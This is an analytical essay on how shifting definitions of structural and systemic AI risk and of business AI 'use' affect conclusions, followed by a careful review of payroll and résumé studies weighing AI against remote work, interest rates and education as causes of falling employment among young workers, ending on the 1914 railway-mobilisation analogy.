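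Krueger (2023) generalized the objection in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He argued that "accident" makes a painfully obvious risk sound unpredictable and absolves the people who took it, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the harm. He expected reckless and negligent deployment to be the default for any unregulated technology with large side effects. He also thought the large majority of the existential risk from AI, meaning the risk to humanity's survival or future, is structural, as with climate change.

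Several people replied that calling something an "accident" does not excuse anyone. John Wentworth associated the word with industrial accidents, where the risk is often very obvious and nobody has mitigated it. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested no particular person or organisation was at fault. Steven Byrnes noted that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu supported Krueger, reporting that road safety specialists are giving up "accident" because it suggests that nobody should be blamed.

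Byrnes asked how much of this dispute was about connotations and how much was about what is likely to happen. Much of it was about connotations, which no crash report could settle. But in one reply to Shah, Krueger made a claim about the world that evidence could bear on. He worried that people who blame the developers will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push them all towards less caution. If other self-driving companies under similar pressure had kept their emergency braking on in 2018, the choices of Uber's engineers would explain more of the crash and market pressure would explain less.

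### Accountability and dynamics

Critch and Russell (2023) used a decision tree in *TASRA* to sort society-scale harms by who is accountable. If no unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility", for which they cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Their example is the 2010 flash crash, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. If there is such a group, up to four further questions follow: did it expect a major impact, did it expect a substantial risk to society, did it intend harm, and, if so, was it acting for a government?

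This scheme assigns every societal harm to exactly one of six types, so its counts don't overlap, which is an advantage over a perspective. Critch and Russell caution that an exhaustive scheme need not be useful. For example, sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive.

Critch and Russell's tree doesn't cover harm as small as a single death, but suppose Uber had made the same decision for a fleet big enough to harm thousands of people. Uber would be a unified creator, so responsibility would not be diffuse. The case would be "willful indifference" if the company had anticipated the danger, and "worse than expected" if it had expected no substantial risk. None of the tree's questions concern pressure from rivals, which made the crash structural in the 2019 article's account. The article's leading example would be classified differently too. A navy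 that builds a system for tracking enemy submarines is a unified creator, so a nuclear war that followed from the system's success would fall outside the type for which Critch and Russell cite the article.

In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024), by contrast, broadened the term. He defined structural risks as "the dynamics that arise from the development and deployment of advanced AI technology" in society, including incentives and imbalances of power, and divided them into three groups. "Antecedent structural causes" come before the AI hazard, such as when a company in a race releases a model it hasn't properly tested. "Antecedent AI system causes" start with the technology, such as when social media algorithms change what people believe. "Deleterious feedback loops" are cycles in which the two drive each other. The Uber crash fits the first group.

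Unlike the earlier definitions, Kilian's treated feedback loops separately, and he acknowledged that deciding which cause came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". His category also includes cases others would call misuse, such as using an AI system to design a bioweapon. He wrote that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and cited the *Clarifications* post among works claiming that most AI risks are inherently structural, although that post had rejected claims about what proportion of risks are structural. Within two years, the claim that any risk can be viewed structurally had become the claim that most risks are structural, which sounds much more like a finding.

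The broad definition makes structural risk too easy to confirm, because if most AI risks are structural, almost any AI disaster counts as confirmation, whatever its cause. Such a disaster would be about as likely whether or not, for example, AI was making nuclear forces less secure, so it would provide almost no evidence for or against that narrower claim. Counting structural dynamics also doesn't measure harm, since a dynamic can operate for years without hurting anyone.

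### From "structural" to "systemic"

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar term, "systemic risk", for something quite different. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks. The risk must also be able to spread widely and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole. The Act's examples include major accidents, help with weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves, so misuse and malfunction both qualify. Incentives play no part in the definition. The Uber crash doesn't qualify, because software for driving a car is not a general-purpose model.

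Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, adopted the Act's definition of systemic risk, while noting that in finance the term usually means the collapse of a whole financial system through connected failures. They narrowed 1,781 documents to 86 and drew from those 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. Competition appears among the sources, as "dangerous development races" and "conflicting objectives in design". The second describes the decision about Uber's brakes fairly well. Competition, which made the crash an example of structural risk in 2019, is therefore classed here as a cause of systemic risk rather than a kind of risk.

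Another of the 50 sources is the difficulty of showing that AI has done harm or tracing the harm to its cause. Regulators have good reason to care about this, because harm that nobody can trace is likely to last longer. But counting this difficulty as a source also means that missing evidence can help put a risk on the list. Uuk and colleagues said they were describing the literature without judging whether any of the risks is plausible, so readers can't treat the 13 categories as confirmed dangers.

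The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines systemic risks as those that "result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI", and warns in a footnote that the Act uses the term differently. This definition is closer to the 2019 idea, because it concerns the effects of many people using a technology that may be working properly. But the report covers only two such risks, to labour markets and to human autonomy. It discusses competition in the chapter on risk management, where it says that firms that invest heavily in safety may lose ground to firms that don't. The report is deliberately narrower than the 2025 edition, and omits bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, partly because other bodies, including a United Nations panel, deal with broader concerns.

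| Source | What makes a risk structural or systemic | The Uber crash |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Nothing fixed: structure is a way of looking at a risk | Structural causes |
| *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* | Incentives as a cause; in the strictest group, nobody at fault | Structural causes, but also an accident |
| Critch and Russell | Harm to a society with no unified group accountable | Too small; if larger, indifference or misjudgement |
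| Kilian | Dynamics between AI and society | Antecedent structural cause |
| EU AI Act; Uuk and colleagues | Large-scale risk from general-purpose models | Outside the definition; the pressure is a source of risk |
| Bengio and colleagues | Widespread deployment of general-purpose AI | Outside the definition; nearest to a malfunction |

The number of structural risks counted can depend heavily on the definition used. The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues has a place for all five of the 2019 predictions, in its categories for warfare, security, power, the economy and fundamental rights. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues includes only one of the five, labour displacement, among its systemic risks. It classes cyberattacks as malicious use and has no separate sections for insecure nuclear forces, monopoly or privacy. A reader who compared the two lists could conclude that four structural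 risks had faded between 2024 and 2026, even if the risks themselves had not changed.

### What counts as "AI" and as "use"

More ordinary words, such as "AI", also shift in meaning. Critch and Russell's scheme covers "AI or algorithms more broadly", so it includes the trading algorithms involved in the 2010 flash crash. Under that definition, the crash supports a claim about structural harm from AI, but it is irrelevant if "AI" means only general-purpose AI.

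The share of businesses that "use" AI also depends on how a survey defines use. From September 2023, the US Census Bureau's survey of 1.2 million businesses asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". EIG, an economic research group, reports that the share answering yes rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about use in any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note published by the Federal Reserve, reports a share of about 18 percent by the end of the year.

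According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the original question asked about AI use in producing goods or services "rather than to carry out simple tasks like ...", and the new one covers "any business function". Allen adds that the survey's designers deliberately worded the old question conservatively, to capture significant use. The low figure was therefore partly intended. The new question measures something wider, so it is not a more accurate measure of the same thing.

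Evidence from Europe suggests that the change in wording caused most of the jump. In the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), Alexander Bick and colleagues report that, of the EU firms that use AI, only about 21 percent use it in production, while 35 percent use it in marketing and sales. They conclude that the American figure jumped because firms could now report uses that the old question had missed. Several early papers had taken the low figures from the old question as a sign that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

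Wording doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Applying the European relationship between the two kinds of use to the American figure for early 2025 gave an estimate of 34 percent, twice the figure from the new question at the end of that year. Bick and colleagues suspect the remaining gap has to do with the European survey's list of eight specific AI technologies, which may prompt firms to remember more.

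The change also affected industries differently. Allen found that reported use rose by 47 percent in professional services, or 10.6 percentage points, and by 159 percent in manufacturing, or 7.5 points. Those figures imply that use rose from roughly 23 percent to 33 in professional services and from roughly 5 percent to 12 in manufacturing. Manufacturers reported using AI about a fifth as often as professional firms under the old question, and more than a third as often under the new one. Someone testing whether AI-using industries shed more workers would therefore be comparing noticeably different groups before and after November 2025.

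Other reasonable definitions give very different numbers for the same few weeks:

| Measure, late 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Workers who used it for work every day in the past week | 12% |
| Labour force at firms that use AI, from a survey of executives | 78% |
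| Labour force at firms that use large language models, same survey | 54% |

The 32 percent figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, and the other figures come from Allen. Large firms are few, but they employ most people and use AI most, which explains much of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. The last two rows differ only in what the executives understood "AI" to mean.

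### When a new definition is legitimate

People have good reasons to change definitions. The Census Bureau broadened its question as firms found uses for AI in offices as well as on production lines, and Bengio and colleagues said they had narrowed their scope and explained why. A change becomes suspect when people apply the new definition to a prediction made under the old one and reach a different verdict.

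Suppose a forecaster said in early 2025 that the Census figure for American firms using AI would reach 15 percent by the end of the year. The forecast failed on the question the Bureau was asking at the time, which gave about 10 percent, but it looks rather cautious on the new question, which gave about 18 percent. An honest forecaster records a miss, and may add that the old question was too narrow and that the next forecast will use the new one. A forecaster who quotes the 18 percent as a success is using the change of wording to rescue a failed claim, even if the new wording is otherwise better. Published results need the same care when their figures change, as the headline figure of a Stanford payroll study did between versions.

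Structural predictions are often open to this kind of rescue. In the Census working paper, only 2 percent of firms had AI-related cuts in employment. Someone who had predicted widespread cuts by that date could reply that "displacement" always meant machines taking over tasks, whether or not anyone lost a job. Task displacement is worth studying, but a claim about it is a new prediction, and the one about jobs would still have failed. Sceptics may be tempted to do the same. Someone who says that AI has never caused a structural harm can defend that claim indefinitely by calling the Uber crash negligence and denying that the trading algorithms of 2010 were AI. It is fairer to decide what would count before looking at the cases.

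Sometimes the old terms are still clear but can no longer be measured. A forecast for May 2026 worded "in producing goods or services" can't be checked directly, because the Bureau replaced that question. The new question gave 19.8 percent in early May. If the ratio between the two questions had stayed as it was in late 2025, the old question would have given about 11 percent. That estimate is precise enough to reject a forecast of 18 percent but not to choose between 10 and 12, and the ratio may have changed as firms found new uses. Asking a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few months would give a much more reliable conversion, and other agencies that expect to revise their survey wording could plan for this.

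The test also assumes that the old prediction came with a way to score it, and most of the 2019 predictions didn't. "AI erodes privacy," for example, had no measure that could show it was false, so nobody can defend it by redefining privacy. Anyone who adds a measure now is making a new prediction, and should choose the measure before seeing how it has changed.

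## Is AI the cause of fewer jobs for young workers?

Labour displacement is easy to measure, unlike eroded privacy. Payroll companies record every month who works where, in what job and at what age, so researchers can test this 2019 prediction in far more detail than the other four. But the records don't show whether an employer stopped hiring trainees because of AI, high interest rates or the difficulty of training people over video calls.

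Most of the debate is about young workers in the United States. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, their employment has fallen in occupations where AI could do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

### What the payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. It follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month.

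To identify the jobs that AI might affect, they used an AI exposure score, which measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. Their main score comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who used a language model to judge which tasks a worker could finish in half the time or less with generative AI. Software developers, bookkeepers and receptionists score high, while cleaners and construction workers score low. Because the score is based on the tasks in a job, a highly exposed occupation may include many employers who have never bought an AI tool.

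Brynjolfsson and colleagues split occupations into fifths by this score. The table shows employment of 22–25-year-olds, with November 2022 set at 100.

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |

If employment in the exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, its figure would have been 110. It was 89, which is 19 percent lower (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Employment in these jobs actually fell by only 11 percent, and the rest of the gap is growth they missed.

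Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent over the same period, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths gained about 10 percent. Employment among 22–25-year-olds fell by 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss. The gap came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. Base pay changed at about the same rate in more and less exposed jobs, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

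These figures count against any prediction that AI would have caused mass unemployment by mid-2026. They may support the narrower claim that AI has reduced employment among people at the start of their careers. That claim is new, since Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not mention age in their 2019 article, and it still needs evidence that AI is the cause.

### Using other jobs as the counterfactual

The comparison in the table is a simple case of difference-in-differences, a method for estimating an effect without an experiment. The researcher takes the change in the group more affected by a suspected cause and subtracts the change in a less affected group:

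effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

Here that gives (89 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −21 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same comparison proportionally, by dividing 89 by 110. Subtracting within each group removes lasting differences between the groups, such as the higher pay of software developers, and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes shocks that affect both equally, such as a general rise in prices.

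The result is the effect of AI only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without it. Nobody can check this assumption, called parallel trends, directly, because nobody can observe the exposed occupations of 2026 without AI. The estimated effect depends heavily on it. If exposed jobs for young people would have grown by 10 percent without AI, the comparison is 89 against 110, and AI has reduced them by 19 percent. If they would have shrunk by 5 percent anyway, the comparison is 89 against 95, and AI has reduced them by about 6 percent.

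The comparison group can also mislead if AI affects it. Suppose that without AI there would be 100 programmers and 100 building maintenance workers, but AI leads 5 of those programmers to take maintenance jobs instead. That leaves 95 programmers and 105 maintenance workers, a gap of almost 10 percent, although nobody is out of work.

Researchers usually test for parallel trends by looking at earlier years, because groups that moved together before the event would probably have continued to do so without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations in firms they could follow back to 2018. The two groups did not move together. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. It lost that gain by November 2022 and fell about another 17 points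 relative to the least exposed by June 2026.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the exposed jobs were only giving up their pandemic gains, the decline should have stopped in late 2022, when the gains were gone. It continued for more than three years, which is a good reason to think that something besides the pandemic boom was involved. But a sceptic can reply that, on rounded figures, the exposed jobs fell behind no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. They lost 13 points in the little under two and a half years before the release, about 5.5 points a year, and 17 points in the little over three and a half years after it, just under 5 points a year. The release date alone is therefore weak evidence that AI took over as the cause.

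Employment held up among older, experienced workers in the same occupations. If a collapse in demand for software or customer service were the only cause, their employment should have fallen too, so any explanation has to account for why beginners fared worse.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as "early, descriptive indicators" rather than causal estimates, though their study's title, which refers to canaries in a coal mine, suggests much more.

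### From 13 to 16 to 19 percent

The study's headline figure has risen with each version. It was 13 percent in August 2025, using data up to July. In November, the earlier text of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported 16 percent, using data up to September. In August 2026 the figure was 19 percent. The headline figure therefore rose by 6 points in a year, but the measure also changed. The first two figures came from a statistical model that compared jobs within the same firm in the same month, so that a firm's general troubles would not distort the result. The third comes from the simple ratio of 0.89 to 1.10. Calculated as a simple ratio throughout, the gap grew by 4 points, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

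Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they changed the headline because the simple ratio "requires no modeling choices". It does require choosing where to divide the fifths, though their more detailed results support the division, since the top two fifths both fell well behind.

The more important reason for care is that one of the original model's main estimates weakened after Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the way they match ADP's job codes to exposure scores and filled in missing codes. When they reran the model with the filters they had used in 2025, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 log points to 5.3 (for small changes, a log point is close to one percent). The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real difference, rose from 0.02 to 0.26. The estimated decline for the next most exposed fifth grew from 10.5 log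 points to 12.8. With looser filters, both fifths show a decline that is unlikely to be chance.

So the headline figure rose while the stricter estimate for the most exposed jobs became less certain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) disclosed this in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* and wrote that it raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The simple ratio is better for tracking the gap over time, because anyone can recalculate it and changes to the model don't affect it. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because it can't separate the effect of AI from problems that affect whole firms.

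The stricter model had also changed the apparent timing. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, February 2026) reported that with firm-level controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and concluded that other causes were probably at least partly responsible for the earlier decline. A start in 2024 fits the AI explanation better than one in late 2022, when hardly any employer had had time to reorganise work around a chatbot. But the 2024 date comes from the kind of model that later proved sensitive to changes in the data.

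### Remote work as an omitted variable

A confounder is another cause that moves together with AI use, so its effects can be mistaken for those of AI. Remote work is a strong candidate, because it spread suddenly in 2020 and affects many of the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that it explains much of what others have blamed on AI. They reason that experienced staff find it harder to supervise beginners from a distance, and beginners learn more slowly, so hiring them becomes a worse investment.

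They assembled 243 million records of new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job adverts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In all four countries, the share of new hires going to junior workers fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. They then scored each occupation for AI exposure and for remote work, basing the remote-work score on how many adverts offered it in 2021 and 2022. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.77, where 1 would mean that both ranked occupations in the same order. Management consultants come near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom.

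In a difference-in-differences analysis with AI exposure alone, occupations one standard deviation higher in exposure saw their junior share fall by an extra 1.34 points from 2023 onwards. Adding remote work to the analysis reduced the AI figure to 0.41 points. The remote-work figure fell much less, from 1.69 points alone to 1.42 with AI included.

The reason the AI figure shrank is omitted-variable bias. When a researcher leaves out a cause that is correlated with the one being studied, the estimate absorbs part of the missing cause's effect. The size of the error follows from a formula:

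AI effect measured alone = AI effect with remote work included + (remote-work effect × slope)

The slope is the number of standard deviations by which remote-work exposure rises, on average, when AI exposure rises by one. Lambert and Schindler don't report it, but a value of 0.655 makes the equation balance:

−1.34 = −0.41 + (−1.42 × 0.655)

An occupation with one more standard deviation of AI exposure therefore has about two-thirds of a standard deviation more remote-work exposure. That extra remote work accounts for 0.93 of the 1.34 points, or 69 percent. The same slope also reproduces the figure for remote work alone: −1.42 + (−0.41 × 0.655) = −1.69.

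The formula shows that the estimate changes when remote work is included, but not which variable is the real cause. If the AI score were a poor measure of actual AI use, some of AI's effect could be attributed to remote work. Lambert and Schindler tested this by simulating a world in which AI caused the entire decline and its score contained as much random noise as signal. The analysis wrongly attributed the decline to remote work in only about 5 percent of the runs for new hires. However, the simulation covers only random errors in the score, not systematic ones. A systematic error could arise, for example, if AI has since learned to do tasks that the language model of the time rated as beyond AI's abilities.

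They also checked firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. The share of junior hires, or of adverts open to less experienced applicants, later fell by roughly 1 to 1.3 percentage points more at these firms than at similar firms that had not. They had no equivalent record of which firms had adopted AI, so this check strengthens the evidence for remote work as a cause but does not test whether AI is one.

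Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) reached a similar conclusion from unemployment figures in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Unemployment among American graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, while the rate for older graduates fell slightly. The rise was in occupations that can be done remotely, such as software engineering. In other occupations, such as mechanical engineering, the unemployment gap between younger and older graduates widened in 2020 but soon closed. The economists estimated that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise among young graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24.

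They call this a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". It uses occupations that people can't do remotely to estimate what would have happened in the others if everyone had stayed in the office, which requires an assumption much like parallel trends. If AI also hurt beginners more in software engineering than in mechanical engineering, AI caused part of the 64 percent. Emanuel and her coauthors respond that unemployment began rising before AI spread widely, and that the differences by age persist when they hold AI exposure constant.

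Their evidence from one Fortune 500 company is more persuasive about the mechanism. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and went back to hiring them when the offices reopened, except on teams whose members worked in different places. Interest rates or a weak economy would not explain why the same employer treated the two kinds of team differently. This is evidence that remote work can discourage junior hiring, but data from one company can't show how much of the national change remote work caused.

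### The same test with opposite results

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation by adding Lambert and Schindler's own remote-work score to their analysis of ADP payrolls. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 points behind the least exposed fifth without the score and 15.2 points behind with it. The researchers also found the same pattern within occupations that people can't do from home, where remote work should have little direct effect.

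They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, using the junior share of new hires as the outcome. The results for 2025, compared with 2019, were almost the reverse:

| Effect on the junior share in ADP data, 2025 | Entered alone | Entered together |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.06 points | −1.52 points |
| Remote-work exposure | −0.32 points | +0.59 points |

AI's effect mostly disappears in the résumé data when the analysis includes remote work, but it gets larger in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this to differences between the datasets. Résumé sites may miss people who don't post their careers online, and ADP's payroll sample has too many large firms and too few restaurants and shops. The countries covered probably don't explain the difference, because Lambert and Schindler found that remote work dominated when they analysed only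 the United States.

The researchers also defined "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the position, judged partly from the worker's career history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age. A 40-year-old who retrains and takes an entry-level job in accounting is junior by the first definition but not the second. If employers have been filling entry-level posts with older people, the two measures would diverge.

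The payroll version also has a problem with earlier years. When both exposures are included, the AI estimate is −0.59 points for 2018 and −0.64 for 2022, both relative to 2019. ChatGPT was released in the last weeks of 2022, so AI chatbots can't explain either figure. With 2018 as the baseline instead of 2019, the fall by 2025 would be about 0.9 points instead of 1.5. The decline after 2022 remains, but its size depends a lot on the baseline year.

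### Interest rates and education

Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the fall in entry-level jobs, while others blamed excessive hiring by technology companies during the pandemic. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so the timing of the interest rate explanation is plausible.

For interest rates to create a false AI effect, they would have to hurt AI-exposed occupations more than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, on average, the jobs most exposed to AI are less exposed to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little exposure to AI. Higher rates therefore tend to reduce jobs more in occupations less exposed to AI, so leaving rates out of the analysis would make AI look slightly less harmful than it is. When they included interest-rate exposure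 in the August 2026 analysis, the gap hardly changed, from 17.9 points to 17.8.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this reply. The interest-rate scores come from events before 2020 that mostly affected goods-producing industries, so they may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies and other office employers. The scores also don't distinguish between younger and older workers. Over-hiring in technology is easier to rule out as the whole explanation, since removing computer occupations left the estimate almost unchanged and removing technology firms reduced it only slightly.

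A broader version of the economic explanation is that employers are neither hiring nor firing much, a view Fortune attributed to Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. A hiring freeze hurts people who don't yet have a job. The effect may be larger in occupations exposed to AI because they more often require a degree, so more of their recruits start at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that don't need a degree.

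Education is the most important control in the paper's analysis. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap from 17.9 points to 9.1. In the larger set of firms followed only from 2021, it reduces the gap from 19.3 points to 5.9, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

How to interpret this depends on why education matters. Students who lost months of schooling in the pandemic may have been less prepared for graduate jobs, so employers may have hired fewer of them. In that case education is a confounder, and the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But generative AI may be especially good at the kind of written, formal knowledge that universities teach. If so, education is part of how AI reduces hiring, and controlling for it removes some of AI's real effect from the estimate.

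Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the larger and smaller figures as the two ends of a range. That is reasonable for the education question alone, but if remote work or the trend before 2022 also explains part of the gap, the effect of AI could be below the range.

### A pattern that AI explains better than its rivals

If several causes could produce the same overall decline, the most useful evidence is a detail that only one of them predicts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for such a detail in the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies what people ask Anthropic's AI model Claude to do. Sometimes people hand over a task, which the index calls automation, and sometimes they ask for help with one. If AI is responsible, jobs should disappear mainly where people hand tasks over to it.

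Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percent less between November 2022 and June 2026 in occupations with one standard deviation more automation, and the effect shrank with age. Using AI as an aid had no clear effect on young workers and was associated with slightly higher growth among those over 40. The result for young workers was similar with more recent data on Claude.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that interest rates, education and remote work don't predict this combination. The age pattern doesn't distinguish AI from remote work, because remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and so would also hurt the young most. The automation pattern is more informative, since it's hard to see why remote work would reduce employment only where people use Claude to hand tasks over. The finding is therefore more likely if AI is a cause than if it isn't (a likelihood ratio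 above 1). The evidence would be stronger if the usage data didn't come only from users of one company's model. Occupations where people hand tasks to Claude may also have something else in common, such as routine work that firms were already moving to cheaper countries.

The researchers also found that the most exposed jobs declined most, by about 19 percent, in the states that use Claude most. That fits the AI explanation, but states with heavy AI use may also have more remote work, so this is weaker evidence than the difference between jobs where AI automates work and jobs where it helps workers.

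### Studies that measure different things

Some of the disagreement may come from treating different outcomes as the same. Lambert and Schindler cite a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that linked surveys of technology use to official employment records and found little effect of generative AI on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Lambert and Schindler suggest that studies based on exposure scores find larger effects partly because they attribute effects of remote work to AI.

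| Study | Outcome | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Number employed | US workers aged 22–25 in ADP's sample | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs |
| Lambert and Schindler | Junior share of hires; share of adverts asking for three years' experience or less | Four countries | AI effect shrinks sharply or vanishes beside remote work |
| Emanuel | Unemployment rate | US graduates under 29 | Remote work explains 64% of the rise |
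| Humlum and Vestergaard | Earnings and hours | Denmark | Little effect of AI |

These results could all be correct. If a firm hires as many beginners as before but twice as many experienced people, its junior share falls even though no beginner has lost out. Young people who can't find work in an exposed occupation may take another job or stay at university, so employment in that occupation can fall without unemployment rising. The Danish result is compatible with the American payroll data if firms adjust by hiring fewer people rather than by changing the pay or hours of existing staff. The Danish study may also have been too early to detect an effect, if firms had hardly begun to reorganise around AI.

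Estimates of the decline differ even between sources that measure the same outcome. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP payroll records with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, for workers aged 22 to 25 between 2022 and 2024. In the payroll records, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed. In the survey, the gap was 2.2 points, and the margin of error included zero.

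In professional services, information and finance, however, the two sources nearly agree: the gap against exposed jobs is 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. The sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where the payroll data show a small gap against exposed jobs and the survey shows a large one in their favour. Part of this difference may come from changes the Census Bureau made to the survey's weights in 2024. There is good evidence that young people in exposed office jobs have fallen behind, but much less that the same is true across the whole economy.

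### Why the question remains open

The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate, mainly because few occupations combine high exposure to one with low exposure to the other. Only two occupations that people can do from home are in the fifth least exposed to AI, and few that they can't do from home are in the most exposed fifth. Any analysis that separates the two effects therefore relies heavily on unusual jobs. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists are exposed to AI but have to be at work, while therapists and lawyers can work from home and have relatively little exposure. Employment in these jobs may grow or shrink for other reasons. Banks, for example, were moving customers from counters to apps long before ChatGPT.

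The causes may also depend on each other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If a company moved its work online in 2020, and this made it easy to pass a trainee's tasks to an AI system in 2024, the trainee would not have lost the job without both changes. The question of what percentage each change caused would then have no single answer.

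Exposure scores also make the cause harder to identify because they describe occupations, not whether employers adopted AI. The firms in ADP's data are anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check which had adopted it. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would be more direct, but firms that choose to adopt AI differ from others in ways that could also affect hiring.

More time will help answer some of these questions. Brynjolfsson told Fortune that "whatever it is", the effect is not going away. Its persistence counts against causes that should have faded, such as a brief correction after too much hiring, but not against remote work, which has also lasted.

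The steady widening of the gap also doesn't settle whether AI is the cause, because a single cut in hiring could produce it. If employers cut their hiring of beginners in late 2022 and then held it at the lower level, the number of 22–25-year-olds on their payrolls would keep falling for up to four years, as people hired under the old policy turned 26 and fewer newcomers replaced them. A lasting shift to remote work could therefore produce a gap that was still growing in June 2026. If the gap keeps widening well beyond late 2026, a single cut in hiring would no longer explain it, and a cause that is still growing, as AI use is, would become more likely.

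## Judging causes when there is only one case

Economists who study young workers can compare bookkeepers with construction workers. Claims about war and deterrence have no similar comparison group, because there is only one international system and we can't observe how it would have developed without AI.

Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem, because one country's use of AI can affect the others. Suppose the United States uses AI to track Russian submarines and France does not. Russia may respond by putting its forces on higher alert, which would affect France too, so France may not be a valid comparison group. Such spillovers were a modest worry in the job studies, since only a few programmers might move into maintenance work. In deterrence they make up most of the effect, because the security of a nuclear force depends on other countries' forces. Comparing pairs of rivals would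 leave few cases, and the pairs overlap, since China faces both India and the United States. Comparing years is no easier, because missiles, treaties and governments changed at the same time as AI, and large wars are very rare.

A researcher therefore has to work within the single case, identifying what should have happened at each step if the claim is true and checking whether it did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared AI with the railways of 1914, which gives researchers a case to practise on. Historians know how the 1914 crisis ended and have had many of the documents for decades, far more evidence than anyone is likely to have soon after a nuclear crisis.

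### War by timetable

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Derrick quotes the line in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for the UK National Archives. In July 1914, after the assassination of the heir to its throne, Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia. Russia backed Serbia, France was allied with Russia, and Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary. Before fighting a major war, each of these powers had to call up its reservists and take them to the frontier by train, on schedules its staff officers had drawn up in advance.

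Germany's schedule was the most dangerous. The Schlieffen Plan relied on Germany mobilising faster than Russia, so that most of the German army could defeat France first and then turn east. Each day that Russia mobilised without a German response left less time to do this. According to The Open University's *What was the Schlieffen Plan*, Germany had abandoned all its alternative plans by the autumn of 1913, so it would have to begin any European war, whatever the cause, by marching into neutral countries to its west.

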